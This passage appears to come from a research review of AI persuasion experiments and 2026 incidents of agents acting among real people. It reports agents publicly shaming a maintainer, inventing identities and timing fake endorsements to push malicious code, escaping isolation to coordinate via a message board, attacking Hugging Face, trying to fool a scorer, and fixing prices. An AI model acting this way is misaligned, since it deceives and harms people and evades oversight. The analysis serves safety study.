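People who agree with a campaign don't always act to support it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports on models that asked people to sign real petitions, which required going to another website and entering a name and email address. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

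The versions of the chatbot that changed the most minds differed from those that collected the most signatures. In the second experiment, the researchers compared eight strategies. Giving information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The prompt that raised signing the most, by 23.7 points, described all the strategies and let the model choose among them during the conversation.

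Opinions changed most among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose most among those who already did. Someone who already wants a tram needs a reason to act today, and more facts about traffic won't supply one. The account based on the volume of information therefore explains changes in opinion but not what gets people to act, and power depends on action. The combined prompt's success is some evidence that a model can choose well among tactics, although it beat the best single tactic by only 2.5 points.

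### When people are wary and rivals reply

In most of these experiments, nobody argued the other side. A real campaign has opponents, and voters who know what it wants.

People may be harder to persuade when they know a chatbot is trying to persuade them. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people that a chatbot was meant to persuade them reduced its effect by 6.8 points. Costello and colleagues gave a similar warning and found no clear change, perhaps because evidence against a conspiracy theory is just as good when its source is trying to persuade. Hiding the aim can also make a chatbot less persuasive. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot promoted sponsored products to shoppers. With a label and a warning, 55.5% of shoppers chose a sponsored product, compared with 40.7% when the model was instructed to conceal what it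 was doing. An AI system that had to hide its purpose from the people it was persuading might similarly lose some of its effect.

The best evidence on rivals comes from research on whether people can supervise AI systems by watching them argue. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people which of two statements about an unfamiliar technology was true. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then defended one statement each, in three turns of up to 100 words. After the debate, the share of correct answers rose from 41.3% to 57.6%.

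A single copy arguing for one statement did not raise average accuracy, but it defended the false statement as often as the true one, so it could have been extremely persuasive without changing the average. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which used claims about COVID-19, gives a better idea of the danger. A single AI advocate tended to make people more confident whether they were right or wrong, while a debate brought their confidence more in line with the facts.

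An opposing debater has to be competent to be useful. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people who watched two AI debaters were right 78% of the time, and those who heard a single AI were right 80% of the time. The AI debaters of 2023 were poor at finding useful evidence and often repeated themselves.

All these debates were about factual questions, so one side was helped by being right. For the tram, researchers would need to let the same voters talk to agents from both campaigns. The effects of equally good agents might largely cancel out, but a side that had a much better model or could reach voters first would probably keep some of its advantage.

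### Whose power it is

In every one of these experiments, researchers rather than the model chose which policy, candidate or charity it would argue for, and software supplied the listener. The same ability served opposite purposes depending on the prompt. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) used chatbots to bring Americans' views on the war in Ukraine closer together, and reported a 20-point reduction in polarisation that lasted a month.

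For now, the power goes to whoever writes the prompt. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) point out that developers could also gain this power, because they can decide which positions their models will argue for even if every campaign has equal access to the models. The tram campaign's agent gains from a yes vote only if the result changes what the agent can do.

To gain power through persuasion, a system would have to choose whom to persuade and what to ask for with that goal in mind. In most organisations, one conversation with the person who grants permissions would give it more power than a thousand conversations with voters. The experiments do not test this choice. A model could argue for trams better than any debater and still fail to recognise that the campaign's office manager controls how many messages it can send.

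Researchers could test for this without asking the agent to persuade anyone. Suppose they ask it to fill public meetings about the tram and let it text up to 50 voters a day. It can also write to two members of staff, Priya and Tom, both played by actors. Documents in the office show that only Priya can raise the limit. After a week, that authority passes to Tom, and the office posts a notice of the change. The agent has a list of 5,000 voters in some runs and only 40 in others, where a higher limit would be useless.

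| What the agent does | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Sends Priya and Tom the same facts about trams | It is applying a habit of persuasion |
| Asks Priya for a higher limit in every run, even after Tom takes over | It has learned to ask for more, but not what the request would achieve |
| Asks whoever has the authority, and only when the list is long | It is choosing whom to persuade by what it could do afterwards |

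An agent that behaved as in the last row would be using a model of its own power to direct its persuasion, which is what strategic awareness requires. It would not necessarily be doing anything wrong, since a higher limit would help it fill the meetings. To test whether the agent seeks more options than its task needs, researchers could add something that could not help with the job, such as permission to keep running after the referendum, and see whether the agent uses its best arguments to get it.

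The experimenters should also vary how hard the actors are to convince. An agent that knew the value of a higher limit might still send Priya 300 words of statistics, because that persuades strangers in surveys. She might want to hear only that the last batch of messages had caused no complaints.

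## Evidence from agents acting among real people and organisations

In the persuasion experiments, researchers decided whom a model would talk to and what it would ask for. In several incidents during 2026, agents made both decisions themselves, and the people they chose had not agreed to take part.

### A refused contribution

In February 2026, an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun offered a small improvement to matplotlib, a widely used free charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, refused it because the project requires a person to be involved in new contributions and he had set this task aside for beginners to learn on. The agent then published a post accusing him of prejudice, according to the programmer Willison (2026). Shambaugh's series of blog posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, describes the agent's post as an attempt to shame him into accepting the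 code.

The agent's anonymous operator told Shambaugh that the agent's job was to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and submit the fixes. When the agent reported comments from maintainers, the operator usually told it to answer them itself, and the operator did not read the post before it appeared. If this account is true, nobody had assigned the agent a campaign against anyone.

The agent was right that a public accusation can win support. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took its side, mostly where somebody had linked directly to its post. But those commenters could not approve the code, and Shambaugh did not give way. The agent had also misidentified the obstacle. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile and too dependent on the machine running it, so they would have rejected it even from a human.

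The agent needed the maintainers' goodwill to keep contributing, and the post was likely to damage that goodwill. The agent later published an apology. It became inactive on GitHub after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down.

How much the case shows about AI depends on who decided to write the post. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. If the operator ordered it, the post shows only that a model will write an attack on request.

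### False reviewers

A more elaborate attempt took place in July 2026, during tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. AISI gave them access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a maintainer for approval.

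The agent handled some social details cleverly. In an episode Willison reproduces from AISI's technical report, somebody warned publicly that the code contained malware. The agent denied it, then used a second account to claim that an independent reviewer had found nothing wrong. It planned to post the endorsement a few minutes after its own denial so that the two would not look coordinated. To plan that, it had to predict what a suspicious reader would infer from the timing.

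The agent's more basic mistake seems to have been choosing the project in the belief that it was connected to the challenge. If the maintainer had approved the code, the agent would have gained the power to harm strangers but would probably have been no closer to finishing its task.

The maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, and AISI stopped the tests within about an hour. It found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm. AISI cannot say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. The agent may have known how to deceive them while believing they were characters in the exercise.

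Lack of memory between runs is a weakness of AI conspirators, but AISI also found agents passing resources from one run to the next. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found the accounts and used them.

### The message board

In the same month, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. The test's creators estimate that about 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated what happened on behalf of METR and the research group Redwood Research, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

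OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to leave messages for one another. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Their organisation was impressive in places. The agent that started the board handed its research to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer sent out roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others. Agents named owners for shared work and announced holds and vetoes, though one agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages so that others could check who had sent them.

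Some agents became recruiters, looking for agents with little budget left and pressing them to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks but could help everyone else. One recruiter argued that its target had nothing to lose, because it had already spoiled its chance of a passing score, and that the result would save hundreds. This resembles the advice that the water board's agent could recite, to start with the members who have least to lose.

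The agents were badly wrong about how they were being graded. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They did not simply submit it, because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a judge would then fail anyone who had obtained the flag improperly. OpenAI was not using such a judge, so the flags alone would have earned full marks. Most of the activity on the board before the attack on Hugging Face went into trying to fool the judge, and the agents broke in mainly to look for clues about how it worked.

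Their mistake was understandable, because ExploitGym's public code does include such a check, as one reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* pointed out on the forum LessWrong. The agents knew how the test worked in general but were wrong about their own case, and an agent could not easily find out because submitting a flag ended its run. They got around this by having agents that were about to finish send back information about the scoring, which was a sensible way to investigate a question too risky to test alone.

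Early on 12 July, many runs ended abruptly, including those of the attack's main coordinators. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. By then, the agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer.

### Shops and public projects

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, in an experiment called Project Vend. The model was told to make a profit, but customers enjoyed getting the better of it and talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. When an employee asked why it gave discounts to Anthropic's staff, who were nearly all of its customers, the model agreed that this was a problem and announced that it would stop. Within days it was offering discounts again, which is an example of the knowing-doing gap.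 The model also misjudged its own abilities, promising to deliver goods in person although it has no body.

By December 2025, Anthropic reported that the shop had largely stopped losing money. The company had switched to newer models with better tools and made the agent follow fixed procedures before quoting a price. But this did not make the agents reliable at recognising who had authority. That month, the Wall Street Journal described a version of the shop in its newsroom, where a second agent acted as chief executive and supervised the first. A reporter forged documents showing that the company's board had suspended the chief executive's powers. The agents accepted them and started giving away the shop's goods again. They treated a board's decision as binding, as anyone who had read about companies would, but did not establish that the board had made one.

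The AI Village, a public project run by the group Sage, gives several agents their own computers and a shared goal. In 2025, its agents raised about $2,000 for charity. They later got about two dozen people to attend an event in a San Francisco park, with human help. While planning the event, they relied on a contact list that did not exist. They could write a good invitation, but they overestimated how many people they could reach.

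The first shopkeeper gave away too much to please its customers. Newer models may be harder to exploit, but in learning to protect their margins they may also have learned to cheat customers. Anthropic (2026) mentions that in a business evaluation, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to fix prices with competitors, although it had earlier called the practice unethical.

### What caused the conduct

MJ Rathbun's post has at least four possible causes. Pretraining text contains many public quarrels, including some in which programmers attack the people who rejected their work. Reinforcement learning rewards agents for getting past obstacles. The agent's instructions included a personality file with a description of it as a programming god and an order not to stand down. Its tools let it publish without anyone's approval.

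All four were present, so we cannot tell from the incident which of them mattered. The agent could also rewrite its personality file, and the operator does not know when some of the lines appeared. Because the operator switched between models from several companies, outsiders cannot tell whose training to examine.

Each cause may also have no fixed share of the blame. Suppose an agent attacks 20% of the maintainers who refuse it, but only if it has both read about such quarrels and been through training that rewards persistence. Removing either the reading or the training would prevent every attack, so each would seem to explain all of the behaviour.

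In a rough comparison using AISI's figures, Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). Both had internet access and no cyber filters, so the gap suggests that differences between the models themselves matter. The models differ in both, so the comparison can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training. Mythos 5's nine runs may also not be nine separate decisions, since later agents could reuse what earlier ones had left behind.

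The tasks also contributed. The agents that looked for ways to cheat on ExploitGym had usually been given programs that could not be broken into as specified. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. But AISI says the faulty prompt cannot be the whole explanation, because agents behaved the same way in other runs where they had the instructions they needed.

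In the message board case, an OpenAI researcher suggested that the agents' training had included cooperating with other agents, which could explain why they treated strangers' requests as assignments. Wijk and colleagues could not test this because OpenAI had withdrawn the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, and the model's training was outside the scope of their investigation. Agents built on the same models did not all behave alike. Readers on LessWrong pointed out one that recognised the attack as malicious and stayed away from it.

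Anthropic came closer to an experiment when it studied incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The prompts had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access. Researchers edited what the model could see at particular points in the record and reran it from there. Clues that the attack was unauthorised made Claude Opus 4.7 much less likely to go ahead. Mythos 5 mostly continued when the edits made it clearer that the setting was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

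These edits show how the information given to a model affects its conduct when its training stays the same. To learn how training affects conduct, researchers have to change the training and keep the situation the same, and Anthropic did some of this too. Adding more training on good conduct reduced the models' tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing, but a search through the training data found no single origin for that tendency. The improvement does not reveal the origin either, because later training can suppress a habit whether it came from books or from earlier rewards.

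A fuller comparison would use four copies of one small model. Researchers would remove accounts of public shaming, threats and office politics from the pretraining text of two copies, then give one model from each pair reinforcement learning on difficult tasks. Each model would work on a simulated software project whose maintainers sometimes refuse its code, with neutral or combative instructions and with or without a way to publish, making 16 conditions. If a model that had never read about public shaming discovered it through trial and error, text would not be necessary for learning the tactic. If only the models that had read about it tried it, and reward made them try it more often, text and reinforcement learning would be working together, as they did when Berglund and colleagues rewarded a model for writing in German.

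Such an experiment would be expensive, and a model small enough to retrain repeatedly might be too weak to plan a campaign against anyone. Developers could still run half of the experiment on a large model by comparing its versions from before and after reinforcement learning, giving both the same instructions and tools.

### A means to the task or a general interest in power

The agents in these incidents sought approval, access, money and allies. They may have done so only because their immediate task seemed to require it, or because they understood that such things help with almost any goal.

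Most of the evidence favours the first explanation. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the assigned task. Mythos 5 looked for money online to pay for a phone number, which it needed to register an email address for its next step. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), the reason agents gave most often for joining the Hugging Face attack was to learn how the scorer worked. They were trying to pass the test, which is not quite what OpenAI had asked for. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

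Two of the agents also gave up power that seemed to have no use. The newcomer that coordinated much of the board's work hoped Hugging Face's systems might control the programs the agents had to break into. It sent others to check and asked them to report negative results too. When they found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, though Wijk and colleagues note that its record ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget.

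In the second, clearer example, an agent near the end of its run had prepared a way to interfere with the scoring. It estimated that this would help in less than 5% of cases and might carry a more than 20% risk of ruining its own task, so it removed the preparations minutes before submitting. Its estimates may have been poor, but it predicted what its own act would cause and changed its plan accordingly. This is some of the best evidence in any of the incidents that an agent's knowledge guided its actions.

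Other behaviour fits a more general interest in power. Agents on the board built shared tools, widened their access to the internet, and gained administrator rights on one of OpenAI's internal systems. Some joined the attack on Hugging Face to obtain credentials and infrastructure that the group could share. One agent that came across a set of credentials reasoned that no hold forbade using them and that it was free to find out what they gave access to. People who gather access before they know what they need it for usually understand that access is useful. But the same scorer evaluated every agent on the board, so they could also have gathered shared resources just to score well.

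Neither explanation fully fits the agents that ruined their own tasks to help the others. They gave up their assigned goals and gained no power by doing so. They may have adopted the group's goal as their own, or done what another agent told them.

Judgements about motive rely heavily on what the agents wrote while they worked, and Anthropic has already corrected one. In July it said that its models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. After running the edited records, it concluded that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. Wijk and colleagues had so much text that they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about.

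Incident reports are also biased, because they cover agents that somebody caught, whereas political chronicles favour the winners. If an agent had gained wider permissions by sending a tactful request to the right administrator, nobody would have reported it. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for further cases and found none as serious, but it was looking for signs of internet access, which a tactful request would not have produced. The agents that best understand their own power may therefore be missing from the evidence.

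Even if the first explanation is right, it doesn't imply a fixed limit on how much power an agent will seek. An agent that wants access only to finish a task should stop when the task is done or the access turns out to be useless. On ExploitGym, many tasks could not be done by the permitted route, and the agents believed that every other route would fail, so they kept looking for more access until their budgets ran out or somebody stopped them.
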